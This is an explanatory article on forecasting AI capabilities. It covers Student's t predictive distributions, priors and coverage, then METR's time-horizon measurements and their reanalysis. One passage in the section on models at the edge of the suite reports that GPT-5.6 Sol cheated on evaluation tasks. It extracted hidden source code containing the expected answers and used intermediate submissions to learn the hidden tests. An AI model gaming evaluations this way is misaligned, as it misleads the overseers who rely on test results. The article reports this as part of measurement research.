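# Forecasting AI capabilities when the mean and variance are unknown

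## What changes when the mean and variance are unknown

AI capability forecasting means estimating how well present or future AI systems will perform, such as what share of a set of tasks a model will complete or in what year a system will first do a given job. Forecasters usually give the answer as a probability distribution, and the most common choice is the normal distribution, or bell curve. The mean, μ, and the variance, σ², determine a normal distribution. The mean is its centre, and the variance measures its width. The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance. In most AI forecasts both the mean and the variance are unknown, so forecasters sometimes guess them and otherwise estimate them from a few released models or a short series of measurements.

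Statisticians have had an answer to part of this problem for over a century. If the data come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the forecast for the next observation follows Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. It looks much like a normal curve near the centre. But with six observations, the tail probability (the probability of an outcome beyond a threshold far from the centre) can be two hundred times what a forecaster gets by treating the estimated mean and variance as the true ones.

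### What the distribution describes

People use the phrase "capability distribution", a probability distribution over how capable AI is, for at least three different things.

The variance can describe how one system's performance differs across tasks. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) profiles six AI systems on 18 cognitive capabilities, such as working memory. The researchers graded benchmark items from 0 to 5 on how much of each capability they demand, then inferred the level of demand at which a system's performance breaks down. The systems differed more across these cognitive dimensions than across model families. A single aggregate score hides that unevenness, so the researchers argue that a figure like 85% on a benchmark is a poor guide to which tasks a system will fail. More testing measures this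 kind of variance better but does not reduce it, because the unevenness is a property of the system.

The phrase can also describe many systems at one date, such as the scores of all the models released in a given quarter. The spread then comes from differences in budgets, methods and aims. Or it can describe a forecaster's belief about one future system. That system will have one score on a given test, so the width of the distribution measures only the forecaster's uncertainty, which narrows as information comes in.

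Confusing these uses leads forecasters to miscount their evidence. The formulas below depend on n, the number of observations, and each observation must be of the same kind as the thing being predicted. A thousand benchmark items give a thousand observations of how one model varies across tasks, but only one observation of how models vary from one another. A forecaster predicting the next model from six earlier ones has n = 6, however many tasks each model attempted. The effective number is lower if the six share a developer or much of their training data, because the formulas require independent draws.

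Forecasters also need to distinguish parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is not knowing the values, such as the mean and variance, that fix a distribution whose form is assumed, while model uncertainty is not knowing which form of distribution or trend is right. Student's t accounts only for parameter uncertainty, because it assumes that the data are normal with unknown μ and σ. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025) describes the same gap in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the largest observations. The theory's formulas approximate an unknown distribution, and the approximation error complicates every estimate based on them.

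### From the plug-in forecast to Student's t

Let y₁, …, yₙ be the observations, ȳ their average, and s² the sample variance, which is the sum of squared deviations from ȳ divided by n − 1. The quick way to forecast the next observation, ỹ, is to use a normal distribution with mean ȳ and standard deviation s. This plug-in forecast treats the estimates as if they were the true values. Duke University's *Notes 13. Prediction* presents it as the main method of prediction in classical statistics and notes the obvious difficulty that it uses a single point estimate to represent all of the forecaster's uncertainty about the parameter.

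The alternative is the predictive distribution, which averages the forecast over all plausible parameter values, weighted by their probability. The weights come from Bayes' rule. The forecaster starts with a prior, the probability distribution given to a parameter before using the data, and multiplies it by the probability of the data under each parameter value. The result is the posterior, and the forecast is

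p(ỹ | y) = ∫∫ p(ỹ | μ, σ²) p(μ, σ² | y) dμ dσ²

For normal data the integral has an exact solution. Vehtari's slides for a course on Bayesian data analysis, *BDA lecture 3*, work through it with the usual uninformative prior, p(μ, σ²) ∝ 1/σ². This prior is flat in μ and flat in the logarithm of σ, so that before the data arrive every order of magnitude of σ is as plausible as any other. (It does not add up to one, and so is not strictly a probability distribution, but two distinct observations are enough to make the posterior a proper one.)

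Multiplying the prior by the normal likelihood gives the joint posterior:

p(μ, σ² | y) ∝ σ^(−n−2) exp{ −[(n − 1)s² + n(ȳ − μ)²] / 2σ² }

Integrating the joint posterior over μ gives the marginal posterior for σ², which is a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution. Equivalently, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Given σ², the posterior for μ is normal with mean ȳ and variance σ²/n.

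Suppose the forecaster knows σ but not μ. The next observation differs from ȳ because it scatters around μ with variance σ² and because ȳ misses μ with variance σ²/n. These variances add, so the forecast is a normal curve with centre ȳ and variance σ²(1 + 1/n). An unknown mean therefore widens the curve but keeps it normal. The widening is only about 8% in standard deviation at n = 6, and it disappears as n grows. The σ² term remains because, as Lancaster University's *Week 3* points out, even certainty about μ would not reduce the scatter of individual observations.

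The last step averages these normal curves over the posterior for σ². Writing v for σ² and collecting the terms, the integral is

∫ v^(−(n+2)/2) exp{ −[(n − 1)s² + (ỹ − ȳ)²/(1 + 1/n)] / 2v } dv

which is proportional to the square bracket raised to the power −n/2. Dividing through by the constant (n − 1)s² gives

p(ỹ | y) ∝ [ 1 + (ỹ − ȳ)² / ((n − 1) s² (1 + 1/n)) ]^(−n/2)

This is Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centre ȳ and scale s√(1 + 1/n). A normal density falls like exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the centre, but this density falls like a power of d. The probability of exceeding a distant threshold shrinks roughly as d^(−(n−1)), with an exponent that depends only on the sample size. A tail that shrinks like a power of the distance is called a fat tail. Each curve in the average is a thin-tailed normal, and the tail of the average is fat only because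 the forecaster does not know which curve is the true one.

### Six observations and a threshold of four standard deviations

Suppose n = 6 and we want the probability that the next observation lies more than 4s above ȳ. The plug-in answer is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, which is 0.0032%, or about 1 in 32,000. Allowing for the unknown mean lowers the threshold to 4/√(1 + 1/6) = 3.70 standard deviations and raises the probability to 0.011%. To allow for the unknown variance as well, we replace the normal distribution with a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The probability of exceeding 3.70 is then 0.70%, or about 1 in 143.

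| Observations | Plug-in | Mean unknown | Mean and variance unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 6 | 0.0032% | 0.011% | 0.70% |
| n = 30 | 0.0032% | 0.0042% | 0.024% |

With six observations, the whole correction is a factor of about 220, the product of a little over 3 for the unknown mean and about 66 for the unknown variance. With thirty observations, which many people would regard as a respectable sample, the correction is still a factor of 7 or 8, nearly all of it from the variance. A plug-in forecast of this event is wrong by that factor even if the normal assumption holds exactly.

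The correction matters much more at larger distances from the sample mean. With n = 6, the plug-in forecast gives 2.3% at two sample standard deviations and the t forecast gives 6.2%, a difference that many users of a forecast could accept. Between four and eight standard deviations, the plug-in probability falls by a factor of about fifty billion, while the t probability falls by a factor of twenty.

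Many quantities in AI are positive and range over orders of magnitude. Forecasters often give them a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed, so the whole calculation applies to the logarithms. Suppose six models' scores on some open-ended measure have a sample standard deviation of one doubling. A score four standard deviations above the centre is then 16 times the typical score, and the next model has a 0.70% chance of exceeding it if the six are comparable draws and the lognormal form is right. The expected score on the original scale is infinite, a problem that also arises in the economics of climate change. When the centre follows a fitted trend, the error in the slope adds another term to the scale parameter.

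### Why averaging over variances raises the far tail

A small example shows why uncertainty about σ makes extreme values more likely. Suppose the mean is known to be 0 and σ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, so that its average is 1. With σ fixed at 1, the chance of exceeding 4 is 0.0032%. With σ = 0.5 it is practically zero, and with σ = 1.5 it is 0.38%. The average of the last two is 0.19%, about sixty times the chance at σ = 1. A smaller σ can lower the chance by at most 0.0032 percentage points, because a probability can't fall below zero, while raising σ to 1.5 increases it by more than a hundred times that amount.

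Closer to the mean, uncertainty about σ has the opposite effect and lowers the chance of exceeding a threshold. The chance of exceeding 1 is 15.9% when σ = 1, but it averages 13.8% if σ is equally likely to be 0.5 (2.3%) or 1.5 (25.2%). The average is lower because reducing σ to 0.5 lowers the chance by more than increasing σ to 1.5 raises it.

The general rule comes from the second derivative of the tail probability with respect to σ. For a threshold at distance d from the centre it equals

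φ(d/σ) · (d/σ) · (d²/σ² − 2) / σ²

where φ is the standard normal density. This is positive when d is greater than √2 σ, about 1.4 standard deviations, and negative when d is smaller. Where it is positive the tail probability is a convex function of σ, meaning that its graph bends upward, and Jensen's inequality then applies: the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function at the average. For a far threshold nearly all the plausible values of σ fall in the convex range.

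Shen, González and Pericchi (2019), in *Comparison Between Bayesian and Frequentist Tail Probability Estimates*, use this argument to explain why Bayesian tail estimates are higher than plug-in ones, and extend it beyond the normal case. For an exponential distribution, the tail probability is convex in the mean once the threshold is more than twice the mean. For a Pareto distribution, which already has a power-law tail, it is convex in the exponent at every threshold above the minimum. They also claim that for distant thresholds the normal tail probability is jointly convex in the mean and standard deviation, but this is wrong because the determinant of their matrix of second derivatives is negative at every threshold. Their conclusion about normal data still holds, because averaging over the mean first leaves a normal curve in which σ is the only unknown.

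Allowing for an unknown variance can raise or lower the forecast probability of a moderate outcome, depending on the comparison. The posterior for σ is skewed towards high values, and with n = 6 its average is 1.19s. A normal curve with that average σ, widened for the unknown mean, puts 21.8% of its probability more than 1s above the centre. The t forecast puts 19.9% there, so averaging over σ lowers the figure. A plug-in forecast that uses s itself gives only 15.9%, and the t forecast is higher than the plug-in forecast at every threshold above the mean. The comparison with the average σ is the relevant one for a forecaster who has guessed σ by picking the middle of a plausible range. Using the whole range instead puts less probability on moderate surprises and more on extreme ones.

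At 4s, the same normal curve with the average σ gives 0.092%. The probability rises from 0.011% to 0.70% partly because σ is on average somewhat larger than s, but mostly because the tail probability is convex in σ, so values of σ above the average raise it more than values below the average lower it.

It also helps to look at what goes into the average. With n = 6, the central 90% of the posterior for σ runs from 0.67s to 2.09s. At the lower end the chance of exceeding 4s is about two in a hundred million, and at the upper end it is 3.8%. The median of these possible tail probabilities is 0.028%, while their mean, which is the predictive probability, is 0.70%. A minority of large values of σ supplies most of the forecast. *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis*, a study of flood risk, starts from the view that *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010)

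 itself sets out early on: the order of magnitude of a tail probability matters more than its exact value. Its estimates also allow for unequal costs. If understating the danger is nine times as costly as overstating it, the figure to report is one that the true tail probability has only a 10% chance of exceeding. In the example here, with the mean already averaged out, that figure would be 1.8%.

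### Priors on the mean and the variance

Forecasters often know something before the data arrive, such as how widely earlier generations of models varied or how far past forecasts missed. The normal-inverse-gamma prior is the standard way to include such knowledge and still get an exact answer. It gives the variance σ² an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters a₀ and b₀ and, given σ², gives the mean a normal distribution with centre m₀ and variance σ²V₀. Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, derives the updates for this prior in several notations.

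These parameters are easier to read as imaginary data. The ratio b₀/a₀ is the prior guess at the variance, σ₀², and ν₀ = 2a₀ is the weight of that guess in degrees of freedom. Likewise κ₀ = 1/V₀ is the number of observations that the guess about the mean is worth. After n real observations,

κₙ = κ₀ + n

νₙ = ν₀ + n

mₙ = (κ₀m₀ + nȳ) / κₙ

νₙσₙ² = ν₀σ₀² + (n − 1)s² + (κ₀n/κₙ)(ȳ − m₀)²

and the forecast is a t distribution with νₙ degrees of freedom, centre mₙ and scale σₙ√(1 + 1/κₙ). The last term in the variance update grows when the sample mean lands far from the prior mean, so a surprise about the centre also widens the forecast.

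When n is small, the prior on the variance pulls the scale towards σ₀ and adds ν₀ to the degrees of freedom, which makes the tail fall faster. Suppose a forecaster gives the variance guess a weight of 10 degrees of freedom and the mean guess a weight of one observation, with m₀ equal to ȳ so that the centre doesn't move. The probability of exceeding 4s then depends on σ₀ as follows.

| Prior guess for σ | n = 6 | n = 30 |
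|---|---|---|
| Half of s | 0.0026% | 0.0035% |
| Equal to s | 0.069% | 0.014% |
| Twice s | 2.0% | 0.23% |

With six observations, the guess has twice the weight of the data in the variance estimate (10 against 5), and moving it from half of s to twice s changes the answer nearly 800-fold. The probability in the top row is lower than even the plug-in figure of 0.0032%. A confident prior with too small a variance can therefore undo the whole correction for parameter uncertainty, although the forecast is still formally Bayesian. With thirty observations, the same move still changes the answer by a factor of about 67. For a far tail and a small sample, a forecaster who reports the probability without the prior on the variance has left out the assumption that largely determined the result.

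Uninformative priors can also give different forecasts. Murphy mentions an argument for a default prior proportional to 1/σ³ instead of the usual 1/σ². In the example with n = 6, this prior gives a t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom and a slightly smaller scale, which lowers the tail probability from 0.70% to 0.33%. One reason to prefer the usual prior is how well its forecasts perform in repeated use.

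### Testing a stated width

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability, and it is wider than an interval for the mean. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the observation falls inside. Duke University calculates that a plug-in 95% interval for normal data with known σ and n = 5 has 93% coverage. With s in place of σ, the same calculation using the t distribution gives 85%. The 95% intervals from the t forecast have exactly 95% coverage, whatever the true mean and variance. Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, give a general theory that includes this result. For models with a location and a scale, the right Haar prior makes the stated and actual coverage agree at every probability level. For normal data, this is the usual 1/σ² prior. In other models, the mismatch typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and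 the prior that removes it may differ from one probability level to another, so good coverage at 50% doesn't guarantee good coverage in the tail. Sweeting and Jewson propose a prior that minimises the average mismatch over all levels, with extra weight on the extremes if those matter most.

A forecaster can reach 95% coverage by alternating between absurdly wide and absurdly narrow intervals. Proper scoring rules remove the incentive to do this, because forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) compares plug-in and averaged forecasts for yes-or-no events. In its example, after five observations, the plug-in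 probability that the next two outcomes are both "no" is 34.0%, and averaging over the unknown rate gives 37.5%. The averaged forecast has the better expected score under any strictly proper rule, but that expectation uses the forecaster's own posterior, so the advantage isn't guaranteed if the prior is bad or the model is wrong. If the 4s event happens, the logarithmic score penalises the plug-in forecast by 5.4 units more than the t forecast (the natural logarithm of 220), whereas their Brier scores differ by about 0.014. At a true probability of 0.70%, however, a forecaster would need 143 independent forecasts, on average, to see the event once.

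## Measuring one model: METR's time horizons

The best-known capability distribution for a single AI system comes from METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed its central measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes that person two hours. The model usually works much faster than the person, so the two hours measure the task's difficulty rather than the model's running time.

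METR publishes a 95% interval with each horizon. For the strongest models the interval is very wide, but it covers only some of the uncertainty. Its width is also little help in predicting whether a model will succeed at a particular task, because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty.

### From passes and failures to two numbers

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are very short software tasks known as SWAA, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and 5 are long machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours.

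METR measures the length of a task by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR has no usable human time for 29% of tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model attempts each task, typically eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure.

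METR summarises a model's results with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer. The clearest account of the method is Alexander Barry's study for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If t is the length of the task, the probability that the model succeeds is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(ln h − ln t)])

The parameter h is the 50% horizon, because the exponent is zero when t = h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

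h₈₀ = h (1/4)^(1/β)

With β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of h, and with β = 0.5 it is a sixteenth.

METR chooses h and β separately for each model, by maximising

Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

where the sum runs over tasks and S is the share of attempts that passed. The weight w is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the same family. A family is a group of similar tasks, and the suite has about 80 of them, with between 1 and 20 tasks each. Because of the weights, a family of 20 counts about four and a half times as much as a task on its own, instead of 20 times as much.

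The two parameters can be read as the centre and width of a distribution. The logistic curve is what we would see if the longest task a model can manage varied from one occasion to the next, and its logarithm followed a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal). That distribution has a mean of ln h and a standard deviation of about 1.81/β. With β = 1, one standard deviation is a factor of 6 in task length. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Barry's figures imply a 50% horizon of 12 hours, an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and therefore a β of about 0.6, which makes one standard deviation a factor of about 20.

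METR estimates both the centre and the width of the curve from the same passes and failures, and an error in one affects the other. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa warns that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so a model that improves on tasks it used to pass 20% of the time can get a lower 80% horizon.

### How METR computes the interval

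METR estimates the uncertainty in h with a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and refits the model. Each repetition draws families at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. It then recomputes the weights and fits h and β again. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the fitted values of h.

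The three levels matter because a model that passes one task in a family will often pass the others, and a model that passes a task once will usually pass it again. Resampling all the attempts as one pool would treat eight runs on one task as eight independent pieces of evidence and make the interval much too narrow.

According to Kwa, the intervals used to be about a factor of 2 in each direction and grew as models approached the limits of the suite. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Both intervals extend much further above the estimate than below it, by a factor of 4.2 above and 2.7 below for Opus 4.5, and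 5.5 above and 2.4 below for Opus 4.6. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, which rules out a low horizon, but it fails too few of them to rule out a high one.

These are intervals for the parameter h. A prediction interval for the next model would also have to include the variation between models. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than one would infer from their separate intervals, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so an unlucky choice of tasks shifts all their scores together.

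The bootstrap is also a plug-in method in a sense, because it treats the tasks in the suite as if they were the whole population of tasks, just as a plug-in forecast treats s as if it were σ. This would hardly matter with hundreds of relevant tasks, but the upper end of the interval depends on the longest tasks, and there are few of those. According to METR's announcement of Time Horizon 1.1 (2026), the suite had only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more after METR enlarged it in January 2026, up from 14. It has no 60-hour task, so resampling can't show how a model would do on one.

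### Reanalysing Claude Opus 4.6

Barry began his study after METR found a mistake in its own code. The program had been maximising the log-likelihood minus a penalty proportional to β². Such penalties, known as regularization, are commonly used to discourage extreme parameter values, and this one had the same effect as a prior on β centred at zero. Since a small β means a wide distribution, METR had unintentionally biased its fits towards success falling off slowly with task length.

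That belief about the width also shifted the estimated centre. Most of a strong model's data lie to the left of h, on tasks it usually passes. A flatter curve through the same data reaches 50% further to the right, so the penalty raised the estimated horizon. It lowered the horizons of weak models, whose data lie mostly to the right of h. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

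Barry then looked for other choices with similar effects. He focused on Opus 4.6, which had the highest horizon at the time, so its estimate depended most on the assumptions.

One problem is that models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A logistic curve gives such tasks almost no chance of failure, so each failure greatly reduces the likelihood of the fit. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve gave the model a 99.9% chance of success, but by only 2.3 if it gave 90%. A few failures on short tasks therefore flatten the whole fitted curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. To measure the effect, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, and the implied slope rose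 from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

Other curves avoid this problem. Barry tried a version capped at a 99.5% chance of success, curves with much thicker tails, a fit that minimises squared errors, and several methods that assume no particular shape, such as a rolling average. The resulting 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2.

He compared the curves by cross-validation, fitting each one with one family of tasks left out and then testing its predictions for that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. METR had given each model its own slope, which meant estimating a separate variance for each from sparse data, and the extra flexibility added more noise than information. The shared-slope curve gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours.

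The choice of tasks had a larger effect. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench problems. Removing the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5–10% for most models, but cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the change comes from RE-Bench. On one of its problems, which involves training a small chat model, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%.

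Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public problems, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. He thinks the model is just good at problems that require gradual optimisation. If so, the 12-hour figure is legitimate, though a handful of similar tasks add several hours to it.

The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. For tasks that several people had completed, Barry found that 80% of individual times were within a factor of about 3 of the true length. For the expert estimates, the factor was 4. Given these errors, METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, just as the top scorers in an exam have usually been a little lucky. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

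To estimate by how much, Barry used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". He added extra noise to the task lengths in increasing amounts, 200 times at each level, and measured how much the horizon grew. He then extrapolated back to task lengths with no noise at all. The correction lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. It depends on extrapolating beyond the data, and Barry says he cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A cruder check, in which he counted every task longer than 8 hours as exactly 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

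| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes scored as successes | about 9 h |
| One slope for all models | a little over 8 h |
| Corrected for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these figures fall between 5 and 66 hours, so Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally stay within the published interval. But they are all below METR's estimate of 12 hours, and the last is close to the bottom of the interval, so a forecaster who centres a distribution on 12 hours has probably started too high. The interval extends far above 12 hours because there are too few hard tasks, and none of these alternative analyses gives a figure in that upper part.

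### What the interval leaves out

The published interval accounts for which tasks happened to be in the suite and for variation between repeated attempts, but not for the choice of curve or errors in the task lengths. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

It also takes METR's conventions for measuring human times as given. Kwa estimates that other reasonable conventions could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, METR ignores failed human attempts, though if a professional gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that. Including those attempts would increase the estimated task times, while hiring faster engineers would reduce them.

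Adding the missing sources of error would widen the interval by less than the sum of the errors, because independent errors combine through their variances. On a logarithmic scale, the interval of 5 to 66 hours extends a factor of 3.6 either side of its midpoint. If errors are normal on that scale and the choice of analysis adds an independent error with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.5, the 3.6 grows to 4.5. This widening is noticeable, but the downward shift in the centre may matter more.

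An interval for h on one suite doesn't account for differences between kinds of tasks, so the uncertainty is far greater for anyone who applies the horizon outside METR's suite. Kwa reports that the same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. On one set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's chance of success, although price should be a fair guide to the hours involved.

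### Models at the edge of the suite

METR's progress report for February 2026 already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models passed almost every task in it. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

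Since no task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, an upper limit such as the 66 hours for Opus 4.6 comes mostly from the shape of the logistic curve rather than from measurement. A different curve could fit the data just as well and give a very different limit.

In June the definition of success caused an even bigger problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR had to decide how to count these attempts, and the three obvious options gave incompatible horizons.

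| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Discard | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | none given |

The first interval contains neither of the other two estimates. If cheating counts as failure, the interval correctly describes how much the result would vary with a different sample of tasks. But a reader who takes 40 hours as an upper limit on what the model can do is assuming that whenever the model cheated, it would otherwise have failed. Discarding those attempts avoids this assumption, but it removes all the data on several of the long tasks, and the upper limit rises to more than five years of full-time work.

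METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. In the terms of the previous section, the new data were too weak to settle the question, so METR relied on its prior.

METR has since changed what it measures. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a general update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). METR's new time-horizon plot includes tasks that are much longer and more open-ended than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon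 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Progress continued to look exponential on some capabilities, but the models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks should narrow the upper end of the interval for coding, but a single horizon for coding and judgment together would also require someone to decide how much of each belongs in the suite.

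### Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, eight attempts at a task would all have the same result less than 1% of the time.

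Most of the uncertainty about a task near the horizon thus comes from not knowing what kind of task it is. In early 2026, Jonas Moss, whose work Nguyen and Fithian cite among the statistical critiques of METR's plot, estimated how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. He used item-response theory, a set of methods that examiners developed to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty from the same test results. In his model, the average difficulty of tasks rises with the logarithm of their length, and each task deviates from that average by its own amount.

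Moss found that one standard deviation of this unexplained difficulty adds as much difficulty as making a task 4.7 times as long. A 10-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than usual is as hard for a model as an ordinary 47-minute task. At two standard deviations, it is as hard as an ordinary task that takes more than three and a half hours.

Because of this variation, an 80% horizon can mean two things. It can be the length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a typical task, one of average difficulty for its length, or the length at which it has an 80% chance on a random task of that length, which Moss calls the marginal horizon. The two agree at 50%, because unusually hard and unusually easy tasks cancel out. They differ at 80%, because an easy task can raise the chance of success by at most 20 percentage points, while a hard one can lower it by up to 80.

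For example, if the slope on each individual task is 1 per unit of log time and the spread of difficulty is Moss's factor of 4.7, the formula above gives an 80% horizon of h/4 on a typical task. At that length, the chance of success on a random task is only about 73%. Averaging the logistic curve over the normal distribution of difficulties gives an 80% chance of success on a random task at a length of about h/7.

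| Chance of success | Typical task | Randomly drawn task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | h | h |
| 80% | h/4 | h/7 |
| 90% | h/9 | h/20 |
| 99% | h/99 | about h/300 |

The gap grows as the required reliability rises, much as the gap between the plug-in and t forecasts grows further from the centre. In this example, someone who wants a 99% chance of success but ignores the spread would hand over tasks three times too long. METR also has too little data to measure a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that this would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

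Moss's own estimates are much further apart than those in the example. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he puts the 80% horizon at 21.1 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one. METR's original figure was about 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR's method gives roughly the typical value and is therefore too optimistic for predicting how a model will do on the next task it is given.

Kwa replied that METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length. At one hour, for example, its curve is fitted to every attempt at every task of about that length, including the unusually hard ones, so its 80% horizon is closer to a horizon for a random task than for a typical one. Barry agreed and added that the shape of METR's curve already reflects the variation in difficulty. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's figure describes a typical task, though he doubted that a simple logistic curve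 could properly capture the average over random tasks.

The worked example supports Kwa and Barry on this point. If each task has a slope of 1 and difficulties vary by a factor of 4.7, a single logistic curve fitted to the pooled results has a slope of about 0.72. Its 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/0.72), or h/6.9, almost the same as the exact value for a random task. METR's low slopes partly reflect how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

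Barry also had his own Bayesian model, which used the random-task definition, as Moss recommended, but produced 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's for the best recent models. He suspected that the disagreement came from tasks whose length METR had only estimated. By his count, people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. If an expert guesses that an eight-hour task takes two hours, the task will look surprisingly hard for its estimated length. In Moss's model, that error adds to the variation in difficulty. Barry measured the variation on tasks with real human times, where it is smaller. Moss accepted that this could explain the difference.

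Another reason to be cautious about the 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes is that it depends heavily on how common tasks with very shallow slopes are, and the data provide little evidence about that. A spread of 4.7 can't by itself explain the gap between 21.1 and 0.8, a factor of 26. If all tasks have the same slope, the gap is widest when the slope is so steep that a task's difficulty completely decides the result. The random-task horizon is then 0.84 standard deviations below h, and 4.7 to the power 0.84 is only 3.7. The rest of the gap has to come from elsewhere in Moss's model, most likely from slopes that differ between tasks. On a task with a very shallow slope, a model can fail quite often even when the task is far shorter than the model's horizon.

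### Does difficulty rise steadily with length?

METR, Barry and Moss all assume that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a monotone spline, a curve that can level off but never turn down, made of smoothly joined pieces. They used the same spline for all 26 systems. Barry had tried a separate spline for each model without improving on the logistic curve, probably because there were too few data per model to determine the spline's shape.

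The shared spline is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for an AI system. A rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore required much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are factors of ten and look identical on METR's plot.

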